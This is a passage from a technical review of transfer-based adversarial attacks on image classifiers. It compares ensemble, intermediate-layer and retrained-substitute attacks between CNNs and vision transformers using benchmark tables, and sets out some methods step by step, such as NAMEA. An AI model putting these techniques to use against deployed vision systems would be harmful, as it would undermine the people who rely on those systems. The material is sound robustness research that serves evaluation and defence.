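If the gaps are in percentage points, a checkpoint with a gap of 2 counts about 20 times as much as one with a gap of 5. This fits the finding that the top 40 of 100 checkpoints had nearly all of the importance. Adding the most overfitted checkpoints reduced transfer. On CNN victims, the rule reached 89.1%, while two random selection methods reached 68.5% and 80.8%.

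The table gives average success rates in per cent on ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The ordinary ensemble contained a ResNet-18, an Inception-v3 and two small ViTs.

| Sources | Four CNNs | Four ViTs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble of four networks | 52.4 | 37.6 |
| LGV from ResNet-18 | 85.2 | 29.1 |
| Checkpoints of ResNet-18 | 89.1 | 33.3 |
| Checkpoints of ViT-Tiny | 40.7 | 45.9 |
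| Checkpoints of both | 91.1 | 61.8 |

Checkpoints of the ResNet-18 beat the ordinary ensemble by 37 points on the CNNs but do worse than it on the ViTs. Half of the ensemble's models are ViTs, so an ensemble of four CNNs would have been a more informative comparison for the CNN victims. Using checkpoints of both networks gives the best result in each column. Checkpoints from different stages of training therefore provide some of the variety an ensemble needs, but they do not replace a second architecture.

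Early checkpoints may work well partly because of a high learning rate, and not only because they overfit less. Li, He and colleagues divided the learning rate by ten every 30 epochs, so if most of the selected checkpoints come from early in training, they also come from the period with the highest learning rate, which LGV uses on purpose. When the researchers changed the learning-rate schedule on CIFAR-10, success stayed between 98.3% and 99.9%, but rates that close to 100% would hide most differences.

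### Where retraining ends and ensembles begin

LGV, MoreBayesian and the checkpoint attack all train a substitute model and optimise one image against several models, so they appear under different categories in different benchmarks.

| Method | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRA | substitute training | model-related | model tuning |
| LGV | substitute training | ensemble | model tuning |
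| MoreBayesian | substitute training | ensemble | model tuning |
| Ghost Networks | – | ensemble | model tuning |

Zheng and colleagues even count Ghost Networks as model tuning, although the method leaves the trained weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues classify MoreBayesian as an ensemble attack and find it the best of that group. Zheng and colleagues classify it as model tuning, and it helps make that their best-performing group. A claim that retraining beats ensembles, or the reverse, may therefore depend on where a benchmark puts MoreBayesian.

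Models drawn from one network still differ in practice from models trained separately. Zheng and colleagues combined attacks in pairs, including SIA, which splits the image into blocks and transforms each block differently. The best pair was SIA with ordinary logit averaging over separately trained networks, at 78.5%, followed by SIA with CWA at 77.1%. Both did better than SIA with LGV or MoreBayesian, although those two methods were stronger on their own. Zheng and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that networks sampled around one set of weights handle heavily transformed images less well.

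### What a fair comparison must equalise

A comparison between these methods and ordinary ensembles should equalise training data, queries to the victim, training compute and gradient evaluations per image.

The benchmark by Li and colleagues lets retraining methods use the victim's training set, whereas an attacker with off-the-shelf networks needs only the networks. Li, He and colleagues tested how much sharing training data matters on CIFAR-10. Attack success was 98.4% when the source was trained on 5,000 images and the victims on the other 45,000, compared with 99.9% when they shared the whole set. Training the source on images from a different collection gave 98.2%. It is unclear whether the effect would be as small on ImageNet, where success is further from 100%. Halving the ImageNet training set to 600,000 images lowered average success only from 61.2% to 58.9%, but that test did not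 separate the source's data from the victims'.

Retraining methods and ordinary ensembles do not query the victim model. A fair baseline for a substitute that needed 6,400 queries is an attack that also uses 6,400, for example by trying many images on the victim and keeping those that work.

Training for 100 epochs on 1.2 million images takes 120 million gradient computations. Attacking one image with 40 checkpoints and ten steps takes 400, so training uses as much compute as attacking 300,000 images. Adversarial training can use several times more compute per epoch because it also has to find the perturbations. Comparisons that omit training compute favour retraining when suitable networks are free to download. If none exist, as is common for specialised datasets, an ordinary ensemble needs several training runs, while the checkpoint attack needs one.

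At each step on CIFAR-10, the checkpoint attack took the average of 40 gradients, while the ordinary ensemble took the average of 4. When Li, He and colleagues enlarged the ordinary ensemble to 40 fully trained networks, ten of each architecture, its success rate rose from 91.7% to 98.2%. This reduced the checkpoint attack's lead from 8.2 points to 1.7, so most of that lead had come from the number of models. On ImageNet, they limited the checkpoint attack to 4 randomly chosen checkpoints per step. Both attacks then used the same number of gradients, but the checkpoint attack could still use many different checkpoints over the ten steps. Its success rate fell to 82.1% on the CNNs, still about 30 points ahead of the ordinary ensemble, and to 26.8% on the ViTs, about 11 points behind.

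## Attacks between convolutional networks and vision transformers

Researchers developed most of the attacks above by testing them between CNNs, and many of them work poorly when the victim is a ViT. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) were among the first to measure this, in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*. They ran three basic attacks (FGSM, MI-FGSM and PGD) on every pair of networks, kept the best result for each pair, and found little transfer between CNNs and ViTs. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) then tested 12 attacks, including DI (the random resizing and padding described earlier), on 18 networks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*.

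Li and colleagues also tested both directions in their benchmark, TA-Bench, using the skip gradient method (SGM). ResNets and ViTs both have skip connections, so the gradient flows back partly through each block and partly around it. SGM shrinks the part that flows through the blocks. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 48.3%, and those made on ViT-B reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 30.0%. The table lists these results as success rates, in per cent.

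| Test | Attack | Budget | ResNet-50 to ViT-B | ViT-B to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmood and colleagues | best of three | about 16/255 | 23.8 | 44.0 |
| Yu and colleagues | PGD | 16/255 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Yu and colleagues | DI | 16/255 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Li and colleagues | SGM, strong back-end | 8/255 | 51.7 | 70.0 |

The ViT is the better source in every row, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the attack. TA-Bench used half the budget of the other tests and still fooled ViT-B seven times as often as DI did. SGM alone does not explain this, because it reached only 13.4% in the tests by Yu and colleagues. Most of the improvement probably comes from TA-Bench's strong back-end, which uses four random transformations and 100 steps, although the networks' trained weights may also differ. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the best transformation-based attack fooled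 a ViT about 90% of the time from a ResNet-50. The very low rates of 2021 and 2023 were therefore due more to the attacks of the time than to any fixed limit on transfer between the architectures.

Attacks still transfer less well between architectures than within one. In the SGM test, adversarial examples crafted on ResNet-50 reduced average accuracy to 17.1% on four other CNNs and 45.1% on four transformers, a difference of 28 points. Examples crafted on ViT-B reduced it to 22.5% on three other transformers and 33.1% on five CNNs, a difference of about 11 points.

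ViTs are not always the better source either. With I-FGSM as the back-end, SGM lowered average victim accuracy to 72.6% when the source was ResNet-50, but only to 85.7% when it was ViT-B. On CIFAR-100, Mahmood and colleagues found that adversarial examples from a small ResNet fooled ViT-B 22.2% of the time, while those from ViT-B fooled the ResNet only 9.0% of the time. All these attacks are untargeted. When Yu and colleagues chose a wrong class at random as the target, success was close to zero for most attacks and victims.

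### Possible causes of the gap

Chen, Yin and colleagues compared several networks and found that gradients from a CNN and a ViT point in less similar directions than gradients from two networks of the same kind. This explains the poor transfer but not why the gradients differ, for which researchers have proposed several reasons.

A ViT divides the image along a fixed grid, so a perturbation may depend on where the patch borders fall. Yu and colleagues found that patch size affected transfer between transformers more than model size did, and that transfer was extremely high when the patch sizes matched. Patch size made no consistent difference when the victim was a CNN.

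A result from Mahmood and colleagues also fits this explanation. Adversarial images made on ViT-B fooled the larger ViT-L 89.1% of the time when both networks took images 224 pixels wide. The rate was 39.6% against a ViT-L that took images 512 pixels wide, slightly below the 44.0% against ResNet-50. Both versions of ViT-L use patches 16 pixels wide, but each patch covers a smaller part of the scene in the larger image. Resizing may also have lowered the rate by damaging the perturbation.

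MLP-Mixer, one of the networks in TA-Bench, cuts the image into patches but has no attention. It responds to transferred attacks much like a transformer. Adversarial images made with SGM on ResNet-50 left it with 38.7% accuracy, within the transformers' range of 36.8% to 48.3%. Images made on ViT-B left it with 25.9%, also within the transformers' range and lower than every CNN's accuracy. This suggests that patches matter more than attention, but one network is weak evidence.

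Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, use "attention" in a different sense, to mean the parts of an image that most influence a network's prediction. When they used noise to cover the areas most important to a ResNet-18, accuracy fell by up to 30% on CNNs but by no more than 10% on ViTs. This suggests that the two kinds of network rely on different areas, although ViTs might just cope better with missing areas. Testing CNNs on images with the areas most important to a ViT covered would help distinguish these explanations.

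**Frequency content.** If CNNs and ViTs differ in how much they rely on an image's fine detail (high frequencies) and broad patterns (low frequencies), a perturbation made of fine detail might work only within one family. Yu and colleagues' results test this indirectly, because one of their attacks, TI, blurs the gradient, which removes fine detail. Compared with PGD, TI lowered the success of attacks from ViT-B on the six other transformers by 7 to 18 points. For attacks from ResNet-50, it lowered success on two of the three other CNNs by 8 to 10 points but raised it on six of the seven transformers. Those six gains were at most 2.5 points, so fine detail seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

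Transfer depends on training as well as architecture. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but were trained differently. In TA-Bench, adversarial images made with SGM on ResNet-50 reduced the accuracy of ViT-B and DeiT-B to about 48% each and that of BEiT-B to 36.8%. The three networks also differ as sources, by about 4 points with the strong back-end alone and by 17 when Self-Ensemble, an attack described below, is added. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, weak adversarial training improved a ResNet-50's transfer to a ViT.

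Training a CNN on the same data as a ViT does not have this effect. Mahmood and colleagues tested BiT models, which are CNNs pretrained on a larger image collection, like the ViTs in the study. Adversarial examples made on a 50-layer BiT network fooled ViT-B only 9.8% of the time, less than half as often as those made on the ordinary ResNet-50.

Some of the apparent gap between CNNs and ViTs may also be a gap between older and newer networks. Adversarial examples made with SGM on ResNet-50 reduced the accuracy of two older CNNs, VGG-19 and Inception-v3, to 2.7% and 7.9%. Two newer CNNs, EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt, kept about 29%, closer to the 36.8% of the transformer BEiT-B than to the accuracy of either older CNN. Tests that use only older CNNs and recent transformers could therefore exaggerate the effect of architecture.

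### Hidden layers in a ViT

A ViT consists of a series of blocks, 12 in ViT-B. Each block has an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. A ViT usually also has a class token, which gathers information from the 196 patch tokens. After the last block, a final layer, the classification head, turns the class token into logits.

An intermediate layer in a ViT usually means the tokens output by one of these blocks. ViT-B has 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, or about 151,000 feature values. The attacks described earlier can use these values as they would a CNN's feature maps. The table gives the average victim accuracy (%) in TA-Bench, with I-FGSM as the back-end and a budget of 8/255. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

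| Attack | ResNet-50 source | ViT-B source | DeiT-B source |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 87.8 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| NRDM | 82.2 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| FDA | 85.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| ILA | 74.8 | 77.9 | 80.6 |
| FIA | 68.5 | 76.1 | 80.1 |
| NAA | 70.3 | 65.0 | 69.0 |

NRDM and FDA, which push features away from their clean values without using the class loss, do worse than I-FGSM on both transformers. ILA, FIA and NAA, which use information about the class, do much better than I-FGSM. NAA improves on I-FGSM by 25 points on ViT-B, compared with 17 on ResNet-50. Choosing a good direction in which to push the features therefore seems to matter even more in a ViT than in a CNN.

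### Self-Ensemble: a classifier on every block

Every block of a ViT produces a class token of the same length, so the classification head can read the class token after any block. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, used this to turn one network into an ensemble. If $z_k$ is the class token after block $k$ and $g$ is the classification head, the attack maximises

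$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} L(g(z_k), y)$$

where $n$ is the number of blocks. Self-Ensemble is thus both an ensemble attack and an intermediate-layer attack. An ordinary attack uses only the last term, so the earlier class tokens affect the gradient only indirectly.

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues found that MI-FGSM adversarial examples made on a DeiT with 86 million parameters transferred less well to a ResNet-152 and a large ViT than those made on a DeiT with 5 million. They attributed the weaker transfer from larger ViTs to the attack using only the last class token. Self-Ensemble improved transfer substantially.

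The early classifiers are poor, however, because the head was trained only on the class token from the last block. In the DeiT models, its accuracy on the tokens from the first six blocks was almost zero. The researchers therefore added a trained module, called token refinement, between each block and the head. It arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, applies a convolution and averages the result into one token, which it combines with an adjusted version of the class token.

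*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) objects that token refinement needs the ImageNet training set and takes a long time to train, and that many ViTs have too few class tokens for Self-Ensemble. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues suggest averaging the patch tokens in networks that lack a class token.

### PNA and TGR: changing the gradient inside the blocks

Pay No Attention (PNA) leaves the loss unchanged but omits part of the gradient. An attention layer's output for one token is a weighted sum, $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the content from token $j$ and $a_j$ is its attention weight. A change in a pixel can affect both, so the full derivative is

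$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial x} = \sum_j a_j \frac{\partial v_j}{\partial x} + \sum_j v_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}$$

PNA drops the second sum, treating the attention weights as constant. For example, a token might have a weight of 0.5 and content of 4, and raising a pixel value might increase the content at a rate of 2 and lower the weight at a rate of 0.3. The full derivative is 0.5 × 2 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2, while PNA's is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so PNA would move the pixel in the opposite direction from the full gradient. Dropping the sum makes the gradient less accurate for the source network, but the attack may transfer better if the way attention responds to small changes is specific to one network.

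Token Gradient Regularization (TGR) reduces the influence of tokens with unusual gradients. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (2023) describes it as reducing the variance of the gradient in each block during backpropagation. Without this regularization, a token with a gradient of 9 would dominate the update if the others had gradients near 1. According to *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024), TGR acts on gradients in the attention layer and the MLP. PNA and TGR compute their objective on the network's final output, so they are intermediate-layer attacks only in a loose sense.

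Yu and colleagues added Self-Ensemble and PNA to several back-ends, with ViT-B as the source model. The table gives the average success rates of these combinations, in per cent, at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Four CNNs | Six other transformers |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.6 | 31.8 |
| PGD with Self-Ensemble | 18.1 | 37.4 |
| PGD with PNA | 17.9 | 39.4 |
| DI | 36.5 | 66.2 |
| DI with Self-Ensemble | 51.9 | 74.1 |
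| DI with PNA | 50.9 | 75.3 |

Both methods were designed around the structure of a ViT, but with DI they gain about 15 points on the CNNs, more than on the transformers. Self-Ensemble lowered success on ViT-L and on the Swin transformer with every back-end Yu and colleagues tried, although they write that both methods improve transfer to all victims.

Li and colleagues found that the benefit of Self-Ensemble depends on the back-end and on how the source was trained. With I-FGSM, Self-Ensemble lowered average victim accuracy by about one percentage point or less when the source was ViT-B, DeiT-B or BEiT-B. With the strong back-end, it lowered the average from 36.6% to 18.6% with DeiT-B as the source, where PNA did almost as well at 19.8%, and from 33.7% to 24.7% with BEiT-B. With ViT-B, it weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 32.7% to 35.9%. One possible reason is that training affects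 how well the classification head works on the earlier class tokens.

NAA, by contrast, was the strongest method with I-FGSM but added almost nothing to the strong back-end, averaging 42.6% over ten source models compared with 42.4% for the back-end alone. NAA measures importance on dimmed copies of the image, so its benefit may overlap with that of the random transformations. Self-Ensemble and PNA change how the attack uses the network itself, which may be why they still help.

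### Mixed ensembles and AdaEA

An attacker who does not know whether the victim is a CNN or a ViT can include both types in an ensemble. Mahmood and colleagues did this in 2021 to break a defence that randomly picked a ViT or a CNN (BiT) for each image. Their attack multiplied the ViT's gradient by a map of its attention, then added the BiT network's gradient. It succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet, but the attacker knew both networks, so the experiment does not measure transfer to an unfamiliar victim.

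Chen, Yin and colleagues tested different mixtures of source models on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They combined the models both by plain averaging and with AdaEA, which weights the models by how well their gradients transfer to one another and filters out pixels where they disagree. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, on three CNNs and three transformers.

| Source models | CNNs: averaging | CNNs: AdaEA | ViTs: averaging | ViTs: AdaEA |
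|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-50 | 50.9 | 56.8 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, ViT-T | 26.5 | 31.0 | 12.5 | 18.6 |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-50, ViT-T | 57.3 | 63.8 | 22.5 | 30.6 |
| ViT-T, DeiT-T, Swin-T | 36.7 | 36.5 | 69.8 | 72.7 |
| ResNet-18, ViT-T, DeiT-T, Swin-T | 43.8 | 49.7 | 54.5 | 72.8 |

With plain averaging, adding ViT-T to the three CNNs doubles success on transformers, from 10.8% to 22.5%. Using AdaEA without adding a ViT gains less than 3 points. Replacing the CNN BiT-50 with ViT-T, which keeps the number of models at three, gains less than 2 points, bringing success to 12.5%. Adding BiT-50 back to that ensemble raises success to 22.5%, almost as large a gain as from adding ViT-T to the three CNNs. With plain averaging, much of the improvement therefore comes from having a fourth model of either kind.

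The combining rule matters most when the added model interferes with the others. Adding ResNet-18 to the three transformers lowers success on transformers by 15 points with averaging, but leaves it unchanged with AdaEA. The earlier test of AdaEA's filter alone also suggests this, because the filter raised success by about 24 points on transformers but only 8 on CNNs.

### NAMEA: attacking the areas a network ignores

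Zou and colleagues reasoned that if CNNs and ViTs rely on different parts of an image, the areas that one source model ignores may be important to a victim of the other kind. In November 2025, they introduced the non-attention enhanced meta ensemble attack (NAMEA). It finds the areas a network relies on with a heat map, which combines the feature maps of a late layer according to how strongly each supports the true class. Each step of the attack runs as follows:

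1. Make two working copies of the current image.
2. Pick a source model at random, compute an ordinary gradient on the first copy, and move that copy by one sign step.
3. Use the model's heat map of the first copy to find the pixels it relies on most.
4. Replace those pixels in the second copy with random noise, compute the gradient there, and move the second copy by one sign step.
5. Repeat from step 2 until 16 rounds are done, using every source model in turn.
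6. Add the last gradient from the first copy to the last gradient from the second, leaving out the masked area of the second, and take one sign step from the original image.

The published update uses only the gradients from the last round, both of which come from one source model. The other models influence the result by changing the images on which that model computes its gradients. NAMEA also strengthens gradients from the middle layers of CNNs and weakens small gradients in ViTs. Together, these two changes add about 2 points.

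The next table gives average attack success rates (%) against nine transformers and eight CNNs on ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255. Every attack used the same four source models (ResNet-18, Inception-v3, ViT-T and DeiT-T), so none of the differences between attacks come from adding an architecture.

| Attack | ViTs: I-FGSM | CNNs: I-FGSM | ViTs: DI with momentum | CNNs: DI with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
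| Averaging | 20.3 | 27.6 | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| AdaEA | 30.8 | 41.6 | 54.8 | 63.9 |
| SMER | 32.6 | 38.7 | 72.1 | 78.5 |
| NAMEA | 46.7 | 51.0 | 77.5 | 83.7 |

NAMEA has the highest success rate with both back-ends, and with the stronger one its success rate on transformers is 6 points below its rate on CNNs. Switching to the stronger back-end raises the success rate of plain averaging on transformers by about 30 points, slightly more than the gain from replacing averaging with NAMEA under I-FGSM. It also reduces NAMEA's lead over SMER on transformers from 14 points to 5.

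The comparison with averaging favours NAMEA because NAMEA uses far more computation. It computes 32 loss gradients per step, plus those needed for the heat maps, while averaging computes 4. NAMEA takes 0.91 seconds per image and averaging takes 0.03. SMER is a fairer comparison because it takes 0.70 seconds. Zou and colleagues also tested whether any altered second copy of the image would work as well. Masking the important areas worked better than keeping only those areas, keeping random patches, or shuffling and rotating blocks of the image, so the choice of area seems to matter.

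### When the missing architecture helps

Zou and colleagues also varied the source models on ImageNet. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, with I-FGSM as the back-end.

| Source models | ViTs: AdaEA | ViTs: SMER | ViTs: NAMEA | CNNs: NAMEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-101 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 13.4 | 41.8 |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, DeiT-T | 20.7 | 21.3 | 28.4 | 43.3 |
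| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, ViT-T, DeiT-T | 30.8 | 32.6 | 46.7 | 51.0 |
| ViT-T, DeiT-T, Swin-T | 36.9 | 36.2 | 41.1 | 26.6 |
| ResNet-18, ViT-T, DeiT-T, Swin-T | 38.7 | 41.0 | 52.1 | 48.4 |

Replacing BiT-101 with DeiT-T roughly doubles success on transformers under all three rules, without changing the number of models. Adding the missing architecture therefore helps by itself here, unlike in the CIFAR-10 test with plain averaging. The choice of rule matters more in a mixed ensemble. The best and worst rules differ by 16 points with two CNNs and two ViTs, but by only 4 points when all the source models are CNNs, so a better rule can't make up for a missing architecture.

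"Transformer" is too broad a category for choosing that missing model. When DeiT-T replaced BiT-101, NAMEA's success rose from 8.6% to 37.1% on the larger DeiT-B, but only from 9.2% to 12.5% on Swin-B. Replacing Inception-v3 with Swin-T, a smaller relative of Swin-B, in the ensemble of two CNNs and two ViTs raised success on Swin-B from 21.8% to 56.1%.

### ViT-EnsembleAttack: only transformers as sources

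*ViT-EnsembleAttack*, published in 2025, tries to transfer attacks to CNNs without using one as a source. It attacks four transformers and makes three randomised variants of each. The first drops some of the parallel attention calculations, called heads. The second multiplies the attention weights by random factors, and the third mixes the MLP's features with a shuffled copy of themselves.

Before the attack, Bayesian optimisation, an automatic search method, sets the amount of randomness in each variant. It makes adversarial images on the variant, tests them on the other three source models and keeps the settings that transfer best. The attack runs all 12 variants twice at each step, so it computes 24 gradients per step, compared with 4 for averaging.

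The method also gives more weight to source models with a low loss, which the image has not yet fooled. Model $i$ gets a weight proportional to $(L_{\max}/L_i)^2$, where $L_{\max}$ is the highest loss in the ensemble. For example, a model with a loss of 1 gets 16 times the weight of a model with a loss of 4. This corrects for loss averaging, which tends to concentrate on models that the image has already fooled. Finally, the attack triples the step size, from 1.6/255 to 4.8/255.

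The table gives average success rates, in per cent, over four back-ends at a budget of 16/255. The CNN column covers seven CNNs and one hybrid network.

| Method | Eight transformers | Eight CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 70.5 | 48.1 |
| Larger steps only | 87.1 | 65.5 |
| Randomised variants only | 93.4 | 78.8 |
| Variants and new weights | 95.7 | 81.0 |
| All three changes | 98.4 | 88.3 |

The attack gained 40 points on CNNs without adding a CNN to its sources, so the whole gain comes from how it uses its four transformers. With DI as the back-end, the full method fooled the four ordinary CNNs 97.0% to 99.2% of the time, while averaging fooled them 60.9% to 67.3% of the time.

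The randomised variants contribute most to ViT-EnsembleAttack's performance, but tripling the step size alone adds 17 points on CNNs. The competing attacks kept the smaller step. SMER averaged about 71% on the same victims and back-ends, 17 points below the full method but only about 10 below the version with the ordinary step size. Tuning the variants may account for some of the remaining lead, though it needs to be done only once. After tuning, ViT-EnsembleAttack needed about a third of SMER's computation.

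## The three kinds of attack under the same test conditions

Most of the comparisons so far come from papers that introduce one of the attacks they compare, and each uses its own source models, victims and back-end. Benchmarks test many attacks under one set of conditions, and three of them cover more than one kind of attack: the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues revised in 2025, the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, and TA-Bench.

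### Three designs

| | Li and colleagues (TA-Bench) | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source models | ten, one at a time | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 for most attacks, four CNNs for ensembles |
| Victims | the other nine, then 15 more | three CNNs, a ViT, 11 defences | up to three CNNs, four transformers, five defences |
| Budget | 8/255 | 16/255 and 8/255 | 16/255 |
| Steps | 100 | 50, or 10 for momentum attacks | 10 |
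| Back-end | I-FGSM or a strong one | plain, as in PGD | MI-FGSM |
| Images | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Measure | victim accuracy | success rate | success rate |

Only Wang and colleagues include ensembles of separately trained networks. The other two benchmarks compare intermediate-layer attacks with retrained substitutes, using one source network at a time. None of the three benchmarks tests all three kinds of attack with the same source models and amount of computation.

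The studies also choose attack settings differently. Li and colleagues tuned each method for each source model on 500 separate images, using the same networks they would later attack. They then attacked 15 further networks and reached the same conclusions, except about which combination was strongest. Zhao and colleagues chose the number of steps and the hidden layer by testing several values, and reduced each attack to its core technique. Wang and colleagues used ten steps for all untargeted attacks.

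### From CNNs to transformers

The ensembles in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues use all of its ordinary CNNs as sources, but none of the attacks below used a transformer as one, so the transformers are a better test of transfer. The table gives mean success rates (%) on the four transformers, calculated from the results for individual victims, and on all 13 networks in the benchmark.

| Attack | Kind | Four transformers | All 13 |
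|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | single-source baseline | 22.8 | 38.3 |
| FIA | intermediate-layer | 24.7 | 41.0 |
| Averaging | ensemble of four CNNs | 54.4 | 66.8 |
| P2FA | intermediate-layer | 69.5 | 69.3 |
| MoreBayesian | retrained, several models | 71.0 | 74.1 |
| BFA | intermediate-layer | 73.5 | 71.1 |
| DRA | retrained, one model | 82.0 | 86.4 |

Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons across categories may mislead, because the methods can be combined. An attacker could use P2FA's objective on a retrained network, or on several networks at once. They recommend comparing attacks within a category and studying combinations across categories, although their benchmark doesn't include any. The attacks in the table also need different resources. Averaging uses three more networks than MI-FGSM and computes four times as many gradients, while DRA needs labelled images and a round of fine-tuning.

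P2FA, which attacks one CNN, beats plain averaging over four CNNs by 15 points on the transformers. This advantage doesn't extend to all intermediate-layer attacks, since FIA trails averaging by 30 points. Methods that train a substitute vary just as widely. DRA averages 82.0% on the transformers, while MTA, which trains a network so that attacks made on it will also work on existing models, averages 28.9%. The specific method can therefore matter more than the kind of attack.

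P2FA's lead shrinks to 2.5 points in the mean over all 13 networks because four of them are sources for averaging, which fools its own sources nearly 100% of the time. Only one of the 13 is a source for P2FA.

The defences also distort the mean. FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM all score between 39.7% and 40.6% on the adversarially trained victim, though their results on other networks differ widely. Most of that score probably comes from images this victim misclassifies even without an attack. An attack that has no effect on this victim would still gain about 3 points in its 13-network mean.

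Some of averaging's advantage over MI-FGSM may come from its extra gradients rather than its extra models. The DEM attack uses only the ResNet-50 but averages the gradients of several resized copies of the image at each step. It fools the transformers 65.3% of the time, 11 points more than averaging over four CNNs. OPS, another attack that accumulates gradients over transformed images, reaches 94.8% from the same unmodified ResNet-50. No ensemble, intermediate-layer attack or retrained substitute in the benchmark matches OPS on the transformers.

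The MoreBayesian result is harder to classify because it is unclear which source networks were used. The caption of the ensemble table lists four source CNNs, but the method's published code retrains a ResNet-50. MoreBayesian's 96.5% success rate on Inception-v3 does not show which setup was used, since DRA reached 95.0% on the same target with only a ResNet-50 as its source.

### A targeted goal changes the order

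Wang and colleagues also ran some of these attacks with a target class, using 300 steps. Mean success on the transformers fell from 73.5% to 3.7% for BFA and from 54.4% to 0.6% for plain averaging. MoreBayesian's success rate fell much less, to 40.7%.

BFA and averaging seem to fail for different reasons. BFA hit the target on only 24.8% of images even on its own source model, which fits the earlier point that weakening the evidence for the true class does not determine which class replaces it. Averaging hit the target at least 98.9% of the time on three of its four source models, but its images did not transfer to other models, the same problem that Liu and colleagues found with single source models in 2016.

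Hidden features can still be useful in a targeted attack. Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) randomly mixes the attacked image's hidden features with those of clean images while computing the gradient. This works more like a random transformation inside the network than like an objective that pushes features in a chosen direction. CFM reached 42.4% on the transformers from a single ResNet-50, slightly more than MoreBayesian. Transforming the image itself worked better. L2T, an attack that learns which transformations to combine, reached 73.7%.

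### How the back-end changes the verdict

TA-Bench tests the same attacks with two back-ends, a plain one (I-FGSM) and a strong one. Li and colleagues built the strong one by searching through combinations of update rules and random transformations. The best combination adds noise to the image, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes and pads the image, and shifts it. It also uses momentum, though three forms of momentum gave nearly the same average victim accuracy (42.42%, 42.45% and 42.46%).

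Adding more transformations usually strengthened the attack, but there were exceptions. Adding a random change of pixel scale to the best combination weakened the attack, raising average victim accuracy to 43.1%, and mixing in other images raised it to 44.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that with these additions the image no longer looks like anything the source model has learned to classify.

The strong back-end makes only one altered copy of the image per step, so it computes no more gradients than I-FGSM. The table shows the victim models' average accuracy (%) with a ResNet-50 as the source, so lower values mean stronger attacks.

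| Added method | Kind | I-FGSM | Strong back-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.8 | 35.7 |
| FIA | intermediate-layer | 68.5 | 38.2 |
| NAA | intermediate-layer | 70.3 | 38.0 |
| RFA | retrained, one model | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| DRA | retrained, one model | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| LGV | retrained, several models | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| MoreBayesian | retrained, several models | 63.4 | 27.1 |

With I-FGSM, every method in the table improves on the ordinary attack, and RFA and DRA lead by a wide margin. With the strong back-end, four of the six methods make the attack worse. FIA goes from a 19-point gain to a 2.5-point loss. Only DRA's own result gets worse with the stronger back-end, going from 48.6% to 51.1%.

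Changing the back-end also has a larger effect than adding any of the methods. It lowers victim accuracy by 52 points on its own, while the best method under I-FGSM lowers it by 40 points. A paper that tests a new attack only with I-FGSM could therefore report a large improvement that disappears once an attacker adds a few random transformations.

The two methods that still help, LGV and MoreBayesian, both draw several models from one network. Varying the model seems to provide a benefit that varying the image does not. Because the same team developed MoreBayesian and TA-Bench, it is useful that Wang and colleagues also found MoreBayesian to be the best attack in their ensemble category. TA-Bench does not test ordinary ensembles, but *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* found that increasing the number of separately trained source models from 4 to 20 still helped with its strongest back-end.

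Some intermediate-layer attacks improve on the strong back-end alone, although FIA does worse. With VGG-19 as the source, the back-end alone reduces victim accuracy to 48.3%, compared with 52.4% when FIA is added, 45.7% with ILA and 44.8% with ILA++. Averaged over all ten source models, ILA++ lowers accuracy from 42.4% to 41.5%, while FIA raises it to 54.1%. FIA's worst result is with EfficientNetV2 as the source, where accuracy rises from 53.0% to 76.9%.

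FIA already averages over randomly masked copies of the image, so its benefit may overlap with that of the random transformations. That would explain why FIA adds nothing, but not why it makes results worse. The harm may arise because FIA gives each position in the feature map a fixed weight, while resizing and shifting move the object to other positions. But ILA++ also uses a guide tied to positions, and it still gives a small gain. Its guide comes from an ordinary attack, so a stronger back-end may improve the guide enough to make up for any misalignment. Both explanations are conjecture.

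Zhao and colleagues reached a different conclusion about combinations. They added either momentum or random resizing and padding to attacks from other categories and found that the ranking of the attacks stayed largely the same. The two findings are compatible if an attack's own idea can still help when one extra technique is added, but not when a whole set is.

### The budget matters as well

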